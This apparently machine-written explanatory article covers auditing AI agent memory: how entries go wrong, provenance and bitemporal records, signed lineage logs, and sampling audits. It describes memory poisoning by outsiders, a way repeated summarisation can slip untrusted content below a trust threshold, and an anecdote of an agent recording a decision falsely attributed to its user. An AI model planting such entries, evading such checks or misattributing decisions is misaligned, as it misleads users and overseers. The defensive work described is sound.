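# Auditing and correcting an AI agent's memory

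## How an agent's memory works and how wrong entries get into it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. It reads a request, calls tools such as a search engine or a calendar, reads the results and decides what to do next. Many agents also save notes during a conversation and read them again days or months later, when they book a table, edit a code base or answer a question about their user. These notes make up the agent's memory, and each item in it, whether a sentence, a database record or a paragraph in a file, is an entry.

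Auditing an agent's memory means finding out which entries are wrong, where they came from and what they have influenced. Correcting it means changing those entries and whatever depends on them. An entry is wrong if the agent treats it as true when it is false, out of date, about the wrong person or planted by an outsider. Agents usually treat such entries as true. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) defines a class of failure in which the agent assumes its memory is accurate, does not check it, and acts on content that is outdated, invented or mixed up.

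### What persists between sessions

Information can reach a language model's answer from two places besides its memory. One is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that hold its general knowledge. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *HaluMem*, a test of memory systems, that nobody can directly look up, change or delete an item of knowledge in the weights. The other is the context window, the text that the model can read at one time, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its tools. That text is gone when the next session starts. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, states that each session begins with a fresh context window, and that knowledge carries over in files, which contain instructions the user writes and notes that the model, Claude, writes from the user's corrections and preferences.

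An agent's memory is material stored outside the model. Software copies it back into the context window when a new session needs it. OpenClaw is an agent that keeps its notes in ordinary files, and its *Memory overview* states that the model remembers only what is saved to disk and that "there is no hidden state". A person can therefore read and edit such a memory without touching the model. But an entry affects the agent only as text that the model reads. Anthropic warns that Claude treats its memory files as context, not as enforced settings, and may follow either of two contradictory instructions, so a correct entry does not reliably protect against a wrong one beside it.

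An agent can carry forward more than notes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, groups memory with open tasks, permissions, credentials and the conditions that trigger an action, because any of them can license what the agent does next. A stored preference can fill in an argument of a tool call without anyone noticing, and a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher.

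### The four stages

Chen and colleagues divide the work of a memory system into extraction, updating, retrieval and question answering. Other authors divide it slightly differently but describe much the same sequence.

At the write stage, a model reads part of a conversation and briefly records what later sessions may need. A fixed rule can trigger this, such as one that runs after a set number of turns, or the model can call a memory tool when it judges something worth keeping. OpenClaw also adds a silent turn just before it condenses a long conversation, to remind the agent to save anything important. The source turn is the message, tool result or document passage from which the agent writes an entry. The write time is when the entry is stored, and it doesn't show how long the content has been true.

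Next, the system fits the new entry in with the old ones. In Mem0, a widely tested memory system, a language model chooses whether to add an entry, change an existing one or delete one. Other systems supersede the old entry, which means they mark it as replaced but keep it on file. The update stage also includes consolidation, in which a model merges or summarises existing entries into new ones. OpenClaw runs consolidation in the background on a schedule and calls it "dreaming". The software scores material from the daily notes, a model selects what to merge or replace, and the result goes into the long-term file. An entry made from other entries, such as a summary or a user profile, is called a derived entry.

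To retrieve entries from a small memory, the software can load the whole file at the start of a session. If the memory is larger, the software searches it and returns a fixed number of the best matches. The user's words often make a poor search query. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" and needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may not resemble the question. Some systems therefore have a model rewrite the question before the search.

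Finally, the model receives the request and the retrieved entries in its context window and uses both to produce a reply or a tool call.

Chen and colleagues write the chain as a composition of functions. If *D* is the conversation, *q* the question, and *E*, *U*, *R* and *A* stand for extraction, updating, retrieval and answering, then

answer = *A*( *R*( *U*( *E*(*D*) ), *q* ), *q* ).

Scoring only the answer does not show which of the four functions went wrong. *MemTrace* (2026), a method for tracing such errors, separates the possible causes: the system never captured the information, a later update damaged it, a deletion removed it, the search missed it, or the model had everything it needed and still answered wrongly. A wrong answer does not prove that an entry is wrong, because only writing and updating change what is in the store. However, Chen and colleagues found that errors in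 the systems they tested tend to build up in those two stages.

What the agent does in one session becomes material for the next round of memory writing. Du observes that one bad write can therefore pollute a store for many steps afterwards.

### Three forms of store

The simplest memory store is a set of text files. OpenClaw keeps stable preferences in one file, long-term facts and decisions in a second, and running notes in a new file each day. All are written in Markdown, which is plain text with simple formatting marks. Anthropic offers developers a similar memory tool. Claude looks through a directory of files before it starts a task, saves what it learns there, and reads it back in later conversations. Claude only requests these file operations. The developer's application carries them out, so the developer decides where the files are stored.

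A second form keeps separate records and gives each one an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. A request for a lunch spot can then turn up a record about fish and meat even if the two share no words. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes Mem0 and another system, A-MEM, as working this way. Mem0 breaks a conversation into single facts, while A-MEM writes longer descriptive notes and links them to one another. The embedding is used only to find the record, and the model then reads the record's text.

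Graphs and tables impose more structure. Docker's *Memory Tool* stores facts, preferences and past decisions as key-value pairs in a SQLite database. StructMem, one of the systems that Garg and colleagues tested, has a model pick out people, things and the relations between them, and stores these as the nodes and edges of a graph. At retrieval, it returns the part of the graph around the names in the question. Fixed fields let a system answer queries such as "all failures of this service in the past week", but somebody has to design the fields in advance. Most working systems combine several forms. OpenClaw, for example, keeps its notes as plain text and searches them using both embeddings and keywords.

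### How an entry comes to be wrong

The most common error is omission, because writing an entry means compressing the source. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) found it to be the dominant error among the three types it measured. Garg and colleagues built a test around a character named Sylas, who draws elaborate maps only when he has just finished a negotiation. If the system stores only that Sylas draws elaborate maps, the agent will say that he would also draw one after meditating. That entry is false, even though every word of it came from the source. In their shorter example, a user is "deathly allergic" to peanuts, but the memory records only that the user is allergic. The system can also leave a fact out entirely, in which case there is no entry to correct.

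A distorted entry contains something that the source does not support. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider an old dislike, and the system stores "Dislikes parrots". Subtler distortions combine true facts. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) discusses the entry "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". The history may support both the move and the job but contain nothing to show that one caused the other. Similarly, the system can record a plan as something that has already happened. Checking each part of such an entry separately will not reveal the error, because each part is accurate on its own.

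An entry can also attach a fact to the wrong person. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the assistant mistakenly refers to the user's friends as Linda and Mark, the user replies about Linda and Joseph, and the memory records Mark. *Is it my preference?* (2026) reports that memory systems often store what other people say in a conversation as the preference of the agent's own user. A retrieval error can look identical in the agent's answers. If a user has two colleagues called Alex and the agent looks up the wrong one's meeting time, both entries may still be correct.

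Other entries were once correct but are now out of date. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) gives the example of a daily meeting that moves from 9:30 to 10:45. If the system recognises the new time as a revision, it retires the old one. Otherwise both stay active, and the agent may use either. The opposite mistake, which is as damaging, is to treat news about one meeting as a change to another and retire a time that is still correct. Garg and colleagues describe a related fault, in which a system rejects "Dan likes burgers" because it already holds "Dan likes pizza", as if the two could not both be true.

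Memory can drift even when no single step goes badly wrong, because a model summarises its notes, later summarises the summary, and loses or alters a little each time. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a preference that becomes stronger each time it is restated. Du imagines an agent with fifty interactions a day whose user tells it on the first day never to call the production database directly. Because this important instruction comes up only once, it may survive the first summary but be gone by the third.

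Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, produced the effect in a controlled experiment. They had GPT-5.4 write lessons from 19 abstract puzzles into a memory and revise that memory after each puzzle. The model had solved all 19 without any memory, and it had the correct solutions throughout. After ten rounds it solved only 52.6% of them. When it drew its lessons from the whole set in one update, it still solved all of them, even after fifty rounds. The material was identical and correct in both conditions, so the damage came from the repeated rewriting. The models lumped together puzzles that only looked alike, and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Because these were lessons about puzzles and not facts about a person, we can't infer much about user profiles from the size of the drop, but the lost condition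 is the same fault as in the Sylas example.

Finally, outsiders can plant wrong entries deliberately. An agent reads web pages, emails and messages from people other than its user, and any of these can contain text intended for the agent's memory. Someone might word a restaurant's page so that the agent records the restaurant as its user's favourite. Ding and colleagues stress that such an entry can go into memory during an ordinary interaction and take effect much later, when the outsider's session is over and nothing suspicious remains in the current prompt.

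A wrong entry does not correct itself, whatever its origin. In experiments with deliberately inserted errors, *MemDoctor* (2026) found that wrong values can survive later updates and reach the agent's answer looking like valid evidence.

### A decision that Philip Ward never made

In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Philip Ward (2026), who builds systems of cooperating agents, describes reading an agent's reasoning while it worked and seeing a line that said roughly "Phil decided I need to do it this way." Ward had not decided that, and he wanted the opposite. He stopped the agent, told it what he wanted and said that the other decision had not come from him. The agent could not tell where the line had come from. An earlier agent had put it into the shared document store, where Ward's agents leave files for later ones, without recording itself as the writer. The later agent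 corrected the document and went on.

Ward does not suspect malice. He writes that models narrate joint work with phrases like "we decided" and "you approved", and that a phrase of that sort had ended up in a file. He worries about the effect of the name, because an agent may question a stale or odd claim but tends to defer when it reads that the human decided something, even when the decision is plainly bad. He says this has happened a few times, but he does not remember each instance exactly and cannot know how many he missed, because no alert fired and he noticed only by watching. One person's recollection is not enough to estimate how often this happens. His account of how the line arose is also a guess, and the practical difficulty is that, without a record of its writing, he could correct the sentence but not trace it.

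### A constructed example: Ines's lunch

The following example and its user, Ines, are invented so that every step is known. An assistant arranges her lunches, and by 24 March its memory holds five entries.

| Entry | Text | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | "Ines eats fish but no meat." | 1 February; correct |
| E2 | "Ines is vegan." | 3 March, turn 14; supersedes E1 |
| E3 | "Choose only vegan restaurants for Ines." | 10 March; consolidation derives it from E2 |
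| E4 | "Ines likes quiet places." | Correct; owes nothing to E2 or E3 |
| E5 | "Ines's regular lunch place is Green Table." | 12 March; rests on E3 and on Ines's own remark |

The first error occurs on 3 March, when Ines orders lunch for a vegan colleague in turn 14 of the conversation and the agent records the colleague's diet as Ines's in entry E2. At the update stage, the agent then treats E2 as new information about Ines's diet and marks the correct entry, E1, as replaced.

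A week later, consolidation turns the false fact in E2 into a rule, E3. The rule goes further than the fact, since a vegan can eat at any restaurant with a suitable dish. It also reads like an instruction, and no longer like a claim about what Ines eats, which she could easily contradict. On 12 March the agent writes E5, partly from E3 and partly from Ines's real statement that she likes Green Table.

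On 24 March Ines wants to go to a fish restaurant. The agent retrieves E2, E3 and E4 and rejects the restaurant. E1 is still on file and would have led the agent to accept her choice, but the agent does not retrieve it because it has counted as superseded since 3 March.

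## What to record when an entry is written

The entry "Ines is vegan" doesn't show that it came from an order for someone else. If the store holds only that sentence, an auditor can ask Ines whether it is true, but can't find out why the agent wrote it or which other entries came from the same message. Philip Ward had this problem when he found a decision in his name and no record of who had written the entry. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, makes the general point that later checks can reach only an entry's surface content if it has no details of its source and how it was made. An audit depends on what the software recorded when the entry was written and on what somebody has kept since.

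### The fields of the record

An entry's provenance is the record of where it came from. Wang and colleagues recommend that every memory write include the source type, a timestamp, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, the operation that produced it, a confidence value and an update history. The table below fills in these fields for E2, leaving out the confidence value and adding an identifier, a validity period and a list of parent entries.

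| Field | Record for E2 | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | E2 | Which entry is this, even if its text changes? |
| Source turn | Conversation of 3 March, turn 14 | What did the model write it from? |
| Writer | The assistant's memory-writing model | Who or what wrote it? |
| Write time | 3 March, 12:06 | Since when could the agent act on it? |
| Period of validity | From 3 March (assumed), no end | When was the content true? |
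| Parent entries | None | Which other entries went into it? |
| Operation | Extracted from a message; superseded E1 | What did the system do? |
| Version history | Version 1, no later changes | What did it say before? |

The source turn is the most useful field here. Anyone who opens turn 14 finds an order for a colleague and can see the error. The operation field matters because a copied fact and an inference go wrong in different ways, and Wang and colleagues want memories to separate raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revisions. E2 is an extracted fact. E3, the rule to choose only vegan restaurants, is an inference, so its record would list consolidation as the operation and E2 as the parent. It should also include E2's version number, because E2's text may change later.

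How much an auditor can rely on a field depends on how it was filled in. Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the agent's software logs as it runs, links that a person or a model infers afterwards, and links that the agent itself declares. They consider declared links the weakest, because a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on an entry it never mentions. For E2, the software can log the write time and the fact that turns 1 to 14 were in the context window, but it can't detect whether turn 14 in particular led the model to write "Ines is vegan". If the model supplies the number 14, the record should mark it as the model's claim. A system that extracts entries from one message at a time has less of this problem, but it needs more model calls, and a model that sees only one message may not know whom "she" refers to.

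### Two clocks

Bitemporal databases attach two periods to every row. The valid time is the period in which the content was true in the world, and the transaction time is the period in which the database held that row as its current version. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026), a paper on a memory system of the same name, reports that another memory system, Zep/Graphiti, keeps both for its entries. A bitemporal store would hold three rows for Ines's diet after 3 March.

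| Row | Text | Valid time | Transaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, version 1 | "Ines eats fish but no meat." | Start unknown, no end | 1 February to 3 March |
| E1, version 2 | "Ines eats fish but no meat." | Start unknown, to 3 March | From 3 March |
| E2, version 1 | "Ines is vegan." | From 3 March, no end | From 3 March |

Let *V*(*e*) be the valid time of a row *e* and *S*(*e*) its transaction time. What the memory held on day *s* about day *v* is then

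*M*(*s*, *v*) = { *e* : *s* ∈ *S*(*e*) and *v* ∈ *V*(*e*) }.

*M*(20 February, 20 February) gives fish but no meat, and *M*(24 March, 24 March) gives vegan. *M*(24 March, 20 February) gives the second version of E1, because after the error the store still records that Ines ate fish in February.

A store that overwrites entries would replace E1's text with "Ines is vegan" and keep, at best, the date of the last change. If the agent had booked a fish restaurant on 20 February, the booking would look like a mistake when judged by the present memory, and nobody could show that the agent had followed the entry it had at the time. The auditor also couldn't read or restore the earlier text.

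In a store with only one clock, a change in Ines's diet looks the same as a change in the notes about it. If she had become vegan on 3 March, E1 would be correct until that date and E2 from then on. She never did, so E2 has no valid time, although the agent could act on it from 3 March onwards. A store with two clocks can withdraw E2's valid time and still show what the agent had in memory on any given day.

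Valid time is harder to fill in than transaction time. Software reads the transaction time from the system clock, but people seldom mention when something became true. Turn 14 gives no date for anyone becoming vegan. The 3 March in E2's period of validity is copied from its transaction time, so the record above marks it as assumed.

### A signed record: MemLineage

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, designed a record for a harder case, in which an outsider wants a planted entry to pass as the agent's own. Each entry in their system, MemLineage, carries these fields:

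| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| *eid* | A unique identifier |
| *content* | The text of the entry, encrypted if the operator wishes |
| *writer* | The user, a particular agent, a tool or an outside party |
| *h*<sub>src</sub> | A hash of the original data from which the entry descends |
| *h*<sub>ctx</sub> | A hash of the context window at the write time |
| *trust* | A level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external) |
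| *P*, *W* | The parent entries, and a weight from 0 to 1 for the influence of each |
| *ts* | The write time in nanoseconds |
| *nonce* | A fresh 16-byte value for each record |
| *σ* | The writer's digital signature over all the other fields |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and it changes if the data change. An operator who has kept turn 14 can therefore compute its hash again and show that the agent started from this text. Once the operator has deleted turn 14, the hash is nearly useless, because nobody can rebuild the text from it. Even when the text survives, the hash of the context window covers everything the model could read, so it does not identify the sentence that produced the entry.

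The signature shows that someone with the writer's private key signed exactly these fields, and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't show that the entry is true, that it follows from its source, or that the writer's clock was right. E2 would have a valid signature, because the agent did write it.

Ouyang and Hou demonstrated the gap with three scripted attacks, run without a live model. Checking signatures alone stopped the attack that used an outsider's entry with an unregistered key. It failed in the other two, where the agent had signed the harmful entry itself, once after summarising an untrusted document. The full MemLineage system stopped all three. In a smaller trial with a live model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent took the harmful action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few runs, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

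The difference comes from the parents and their weights. Higher trust levels mean less trust, and an entry *c* takes its level from its parents *p* by the rule

trust(*c*) = max<sub>*p*</sub> **1**[*w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*] · trust(*p*),

where *w*(*p*, *c*) is the weight of the parent and the bracket counts as 1 if that weight exceeds a threshold *τ*, and as 0 otherwise. A summary of an external web page (level 3) with weight 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3 is therefore itself at level 3, and the software blocks sensitive actions that rest on it. But suppose the measured weight shrinks by a factor of 0.7 with each further summary. The fifth link then has weight 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, which is below the threshold, and the last summary counts as trusted. An entry with no recorded parents also counts as trusted by default, and missing links do further harm when someone tries to repair derived entries.

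The weights are estimates. The MemLineage method that needs the least computation gives weight 1 to every entry the agent had just retrieved. If E4, the note about quiet places, was in the context window when the agent wrote E3, this method would list it as a full parent of E3 even though it contributed nothing. A second method has another model score each parent's influence. A third reads the attention values inside the agent's model, which requires access to its parameters.

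MemLineage also enters each record in an append-only log. Deleting an entry adds a marker with the entry's identifier and the reason for the deletion, and the log keeps the proof that the entry existed. This protects an audit against someone quietly removing evidence. Wang and colleagues found no such protection in the descriptions of the tracing systems they compared, so an auditor of those systems has to trust whoever holds the log.

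None of this would flag E2. MemLineage classes the user's own messages as trusted, and E2 comes from a message that Ines really sent.

### Where an entry came from, whether it still applies, and what it supports

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a note's origin and its validity as separate questions. The setting is a team of agents in which one leaves and later returns with its old notes. In the paper's example, the agent has saved an itinerary, and the team replaces the hotel while the agent is away. The note about the old hotel is relevant to the task and faithful to its source, but the agent should no longer act on it.

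When the agent returns, TRACE admits an old entry *m* only if it passes four separate checks:

*A*(*m*) ∧ *T*(*m*) ∧ *U*(*m*) ∧ *P*(*m*).

*A* tests whether the agent's role permits it to use the entry, *T* whether the entry is still in force, *U* whether the entry applies to the present task, and *P* whether the entry has a receipt that ties it to its source. Xiong and colleagues state that *P* does not certify the source's statement as true, and that an outdated entry can have an authentic receipt while a current one has none. Because the checks are separate, the log can record the reason for each rejection, and an entry can't pass merely because it is recent.

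It is easy to tell that an entry no longer applies when a later event explicitly cancels it, but harder when the event removes something the entry depends on. If a traveller changes destination, the old train recommendation is useless even if nobody mentions the train. TRACE has a model search later events for such dependencies and then check each candidate against the record. On a test made up of these cases, TRACE's accuracy with one model, Qwen, was 52.3%, against 30.0% for the best of the simpler policies in that comparison. On another test, where the updates stated what they replaced, TRACE brought no consistent gain.

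The checks also use more tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). In a subset of the first test, TRACE used about 2.3 times as many as the simpler policies. A rival system that works out the consequences of each change when writing it to memory scored 80.6% on that subset, compared with TRACE's 58.9%, but used about four times as many tokens as TRACE.

Wang and colleagues note that a false entry can cause an action while supporting nothing. On 24 March, E2 helped cause the rejection of the fish restaurant. Its source, turn 14, supports the claim that Ines ordered a vegan lunch for a colleague, but no claim about her own diet. It is therefore correct to record that "E2 came from turn 14" but incorrect to record that "turn 14 supports E2".

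An entry can be false even if its source fully supports it. Joshi notes that a user may say something untrue, ambiguous or sarcastic, and that provenance then establishes what the user said but not whether it was true. If Ines had joked after a week of salads that she was vegan now, E2 would match its source word for word. An auditor can use the record to check an entry against its source, but needs Ines or some other evidence to check whether the source is true.

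### Keeping the original turns

All these comparisons require the source turn, so a pointer to turn 14 is useless once the system has deleted the conversation. Joshi's system, Eywa, therefore follows the principle of "evidence before belief" and stores the original messages before a model derives facts from them. Eywa may revise or delete a derived fact, but it may not silently change the message the fact came from.

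Eywa also uses the stored messages to check new entries. Values such as dates, amounts, version numbers and names must match the source text exactly, which catches errors such as a model changing 10:45 to 10:15. A simple match would not catch E2, because the word "vegan" occurs in turn 14. E2 applies the word to the wrong person, which Joshi lists as a separate kind of failure.

One objection to storing raw conversation is that it makes a poor memory, because it is long and repetitive and most of it never matters again. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, using LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations with about 600 turns each. They stored the conversations as raw chunks of three turns, as facts extracted by a model in the manner of Mem0, and as one summary per session in the manner of the earlier MemGPT. They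 searched each form by comparing embeddings, by matching keywords with BM25, and by pooling the results of both and having a model rerank them. For each combination, GPT-5-mini answered the same 1,540 questions, receiving the five best entries for each, and a model judged the answers.

| Correct answers | Embeddings | Keywords | Both, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw three-turn chunks | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
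| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Session summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |

Raw chunks scored about 4 to 10 percentage points higher than extracted facts under all three search methods, and storing them needed no model calls. Summaries did better than raw chunks only with keyword search. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the search method matters more than the form of storage, and the averages support this, at 57.1% for keyword search and 77.2% for the reranked search. But they understate the effect of storage, reporting a spread of 3 to 8 points between the three forms when their table shows about 8 points under two of the search methods and 13 under keyword search.

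The experiment used only one model and one benchmark, and its extracted facts and summaries came from imitations of Mem0 and MemGPT, not from the products. The budget was five entries regardless of length, and five chunks of conversation can hold much more than five single facts. Yuan and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink if the context window is tight. They measured answers to questions, so the result doesn't show that raw turns make an audit succeed. It does weaken the case for discarding raw turns, since an agent that kept them instead of extracted facts did no worse in this test. A system can also keep both, using the facts for everyday search and the turns for checking.

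### What deployed systems record

Cloudflare's managed memory service stores raw messages verbatim alongside the entries that a model extracts from them, according to the company's *How Agent Memory works*. The service sorts entries into facts, events, instructions and short-lived tasks. Facts and instructions also get a topic key, and a new entry supersedes an older one with the same key. The service keeps the full history and returns the latest version.

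In such a service E1 would survive E2, and the order for the colleague would still be in the transcript. But the documentation mentions no link from an extracted entry to the message behind it. Without one, the auditor has to search the transcript for a message that might have produced "Ines is vegan". Each message does have an identifier, which the service computes from the message's content and session so that sending it twice creates no duplicate. On that description, two identical replies in one session, such as "yes" to two different questions, would share an identifier, and a link to it would be ambiguous.

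The evidence on other widely used systems is less direct. According to Joshi, Zep/Graphiti has the two clocks, so it can in principle show what the memory held on a given day. Wang and colleagues rated Mem0 and MemGPT, the research system that became Letta. Both have documented mechanisms for writing and retrieving entries, but that doesn't establish that each entry records its source turn. When entries conflict, both systems expose relevant information but leave the handling to someone else. Mem0 gets partial marks for detecting outdated entries and for checking entries against evidence, while MemGPT has no mechanism for checking them against evidence. The survey cites a 2025 paper for Mem0 and a 2023 paper for MemGPT, so the current products may record more. The ratings also come from a single group of researchers, with no independent second rater.

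An agent that keeps its memory in text files relies on other tools to record details about each entry. Version control saves each successive state of a file, which provides the history and write times, but someone still has to record which conversation turn each entry came from.

### What the record costs

The fields take up little space. In MemLineage, the identifier, two hashes, nonce and signature total 160 bytes per entry. The conversations take more space, and the context window takes the most. To use the context window's hash, an operator has to keep all the text the model could read at each write, including instructions and tool results that hardly change between writes.

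Signing the record adds little processing time. Ouyang and Hou measured a median of 0.21 milliseconds to write an entry and 0.08 to verify one, while a call to a large model typically takes between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. These times exclude the extra model call per write if a second model estimates the parents' influence. Proofs that an entry is in the log may also become slow as the log grows. They took 16 microseconds with 16 entries and 299 with 256, a roughly proportional increase.

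More of the effort goes into instrumentation, the code that fills in the fields, which has to run wherever the agent reads or writes memory. MemLineage's code records which entries the agent last retrieved and lists them as candidate parents of whatever the agent writes next. If a tool or cooperating agent writes to the store by another route, its entries have no recorded history, as happened with the line about Ward's supposed decision.

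Privacy risk grows as the record becomes more useful. The entry "Ines is vegan" contains a few words about one person, but turn 14 contains a colleague's diet and perhaps their name, and that colleague has never used the assistant or agreed to have this information stored. For this kind of reason, Joshi requires that a user's evidence remain deletable, even though nobody may edit it. Deletion has to reach every copy, since old text can survive elsewhere in the system, and it removes the means of checking whatever the agent derived from that evidence. An operator can limit the exposure by keeping the turns for a fixed period and restricting who may open them, but an error that surfaces after that period may be impossible to trace.

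### Showing the record to the agent

An agent can use provenance too, if the software displays it next to the entry. *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, Shub Argha's abstract for a conference talk scheduled for October 2026, describes software that placed a notice before stored text, warning that another agent had written it and that it might be out of date. The abstract reports that one class of contamination fell from 88.8% to 33.3% in controlled testing.

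That is a large drop, but the abstract doesn't name the model, describe the method, give the number of trials or define contamination. Eight cases out of nine and three out of nine would give almost exactly these percentages, so the test may have been very small. The notice contained two warnings, and the figures don't show which of them caused the drop. Argha acknowledges that other classes of attack remain unsolved. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* calls the result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary", since a third of the cases still got through.

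Argha combines the notice with a footer that states who wrote the entry and when, and with references to the state of the files at that time. The agent can check these. With only a general warning, Ines's assistant would know to be careful with E2, but with a reference to turn 14 it could read the original order before turning down her restaurant.

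## Finding the entry behind a wrong answer

People look for wrong entries either during routine inspections or after a user objects to something the agent did, as when Ines's assistant turned down a fish restaurant. In a routine inspection, an operator compares the entries with their sources. After a complaint, whoever investigates has to trace one answer back to the few entries that caused it.

### Inspecting a sample

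An auditor can read a small memory like Ines's from end to end. If the store holds thousands of entries, the auditor draws some at random, opens the source turn of each and asks whether the turn supports the entry. If a fraction *p* of all entries is wrong, the chance that *n* random entries include at least one wrong one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance reaches 95% when

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

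For an error rate of 2%, the formula gives 148.3, so the auditor needs to check 149 entries. For a rate of 0.5%, the auditor needs to check 598. The formula assumes that the store is much larger than the sample and that the auditor recognises every wrong entry. An auditor who overlooks one error in five needs to check 186 entries at the 2% rate.

If a sample of 149 entries contains no errors, an error rate of 2% or more is unlikely, but the store may still contain wrong entries. If 200 entries in a memory of 10,000 are wrong, a sample of that size will include about three of them and miss the rest. The chance that it includes one particular entry, such as E2, is only 1.5%. The errors found in a sample are most useful for revealing patterns. If two of them attach somebody else's diet to the user, the auditor can search the whole store for entries about food.

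Sampling entries also can't reveal facts the system never stored. To find these omissions, the auditor has to pick source turns at random and ask what the memory should contain from each.

### Error rates in tests

Chen and colleagues made both comparisons in their HaluMem test. They generated life histories and 30,073 rounds of dialogue for 20 invented users, with an answer key of 14,948 annotated items. After each session, GPT-4o compared the memory system's contents with this key. Eight annotators reviewed 700 sessions and found 95.7% of the material correct. The results below leave out Mem0's graph version, which scored much like the ordinary one.

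| System | Facts stored | Accuracy of entries | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 35.3% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3% | 55.5% |

With accuracy this low, an auditor who checked about seven random entries from any of the first four systems would have a 95% chance of finding an error. Zep's row has gaps because its interface does not list the entries made from a given session, and an outside auditor would have the same problem.

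Mem0's errors were concentrated in entries that matched nothing in the key. Only about 14% of these 5,700 or so entries were accurate (calculated from the published counts), compared with 86% of the entries that did match an item. An inspector might therefore start with entries that don't seem worth recording. Some of these may be true but trivial, though, because Chen and colleagues' task penalises irrelevant entries as well as invented ones.

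The dialogues also contained traps, in which the assistant said something false about the user and the user did not respond. Memobase kept 80.8% of these false statements out of its memory. MemOS, which stored the most facts, kept out only 44.9%, the lowest share of any system. Chen and at least four others who wrote the test also worked on MemOS, so its lead in the table deserves independent confirmation. The rates also depend heavily on the setting. When Chen and colleagues padded the dialogues with irrelevant material, to about a million tokens per user, the share of facts that Mem0 stored fell from 42.9% to 3.2%, while the share that MemOS stored rose to 81.9%.

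*TRUSTMEM* reports far lower error rates because it measures the share of individual memory updates that contain an error. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, receives the memory before the update, the new material and the changes the agent made. It marks an omission if key information is missing, a corruption if the agent altered a fact, and a hallucination if the agent added something unsupported. The researchers' system, trained to avoid these errors, omitted key information in 8.08% of updates, corrupted a fact in 0.14% and added unsupported information in 0.01%. The lowest rates among competing systems were roughly 13.5%, 0.7% and 0.02%, respectively.

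Yet the trained system's entries were only 67.8% accurate on HaluMem. The judge in the first test counted an error only if it would plausibly spoil a later answer, and it mostly read reference passages, scientific abstracts and labelled examples, with no traps. Before putting a value for *p* into the formula above, an auditor has to decide what counts as an error and whether to count entries or updates.

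The errors show what to look for when checking sources. In one case, the source stated that none of a church's mosaics had survived, but the agent stored a description of lively mosaics covering the walls. In another, the source was a list of labelled practice commands, such as "add new email to contacts", but the agent recorded that the user had added an email on a particular date. Small additions are easy to miss. One entry that *TRUSTMEM* gives as a good example places RAAF Base Edinburgh, an Australian air base, "near Edinburgh", which the source passage does not state.

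Derived entries need more care because the judge accepts new content if either the new material or the existing memory supports it. E3, the rule to choose only vegan restaurants, would pass because E2 supports it. To find the error, an inspector has to trace E3 back through E2 to the conversation of 3 March.

### From a complaint to the suspects

Ines's complaint gives the auditor a specific request and a specific wrong response to test. The easiest test is to repeat the request with the memory switched off. If the assistant still turns down the fish restaurant, the cause is in its instructions, its tools or the model, and searching the memory won't find it. If it now accepts the restaurant, something in the memory changed its decision. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the auditor should run the request several times with the memory on and several times with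 it off. The test is less informative when the question needs memory. An agent without memory can't know when a user's next meeting is, so its failure to answer shows only that the wrong time it gave earlier probably came from the memory.

Next, the auditor reads the entries the agent retrieved. For Ines, these were E2, E3 and E4, which narrows the possible sources of the wrong answer from five entries to three. The list also shows that the correct entry, E1, did not reach the model. If the software did not record what it retrieved, the auditor can repeat the search, provided the store has not changed since.

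At this point it is tempting to collect many past requests and calculate which entries tend to accompany failures. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that this usually can't work. Most agents retrieve the same number of entries, *k*, for every request. In the simplest model, the expected success of an answer is a baseline *b* plus the values *φ* of the retrieved entries:

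success = *b* + *φ*<sub>1</sub> + … + *φ*<sub>*k*</sub>.

Adding any amount *s* to the value of every entry and subtracting *ks* from the baseline leaves every prediction unchanged. Infinitely many sets of values therefore fit the log, and further requests don't help, because each one also retrieves *k* entries. The proof also covers models in which entries affect one another. Across 14 standard benchmarks and 55 configurations, Behnam found no entry whose value the log determined. Entries that always appear together, as E2 and E3 might for every request about food, pose a further problem, because the log can determine at most their combined value.

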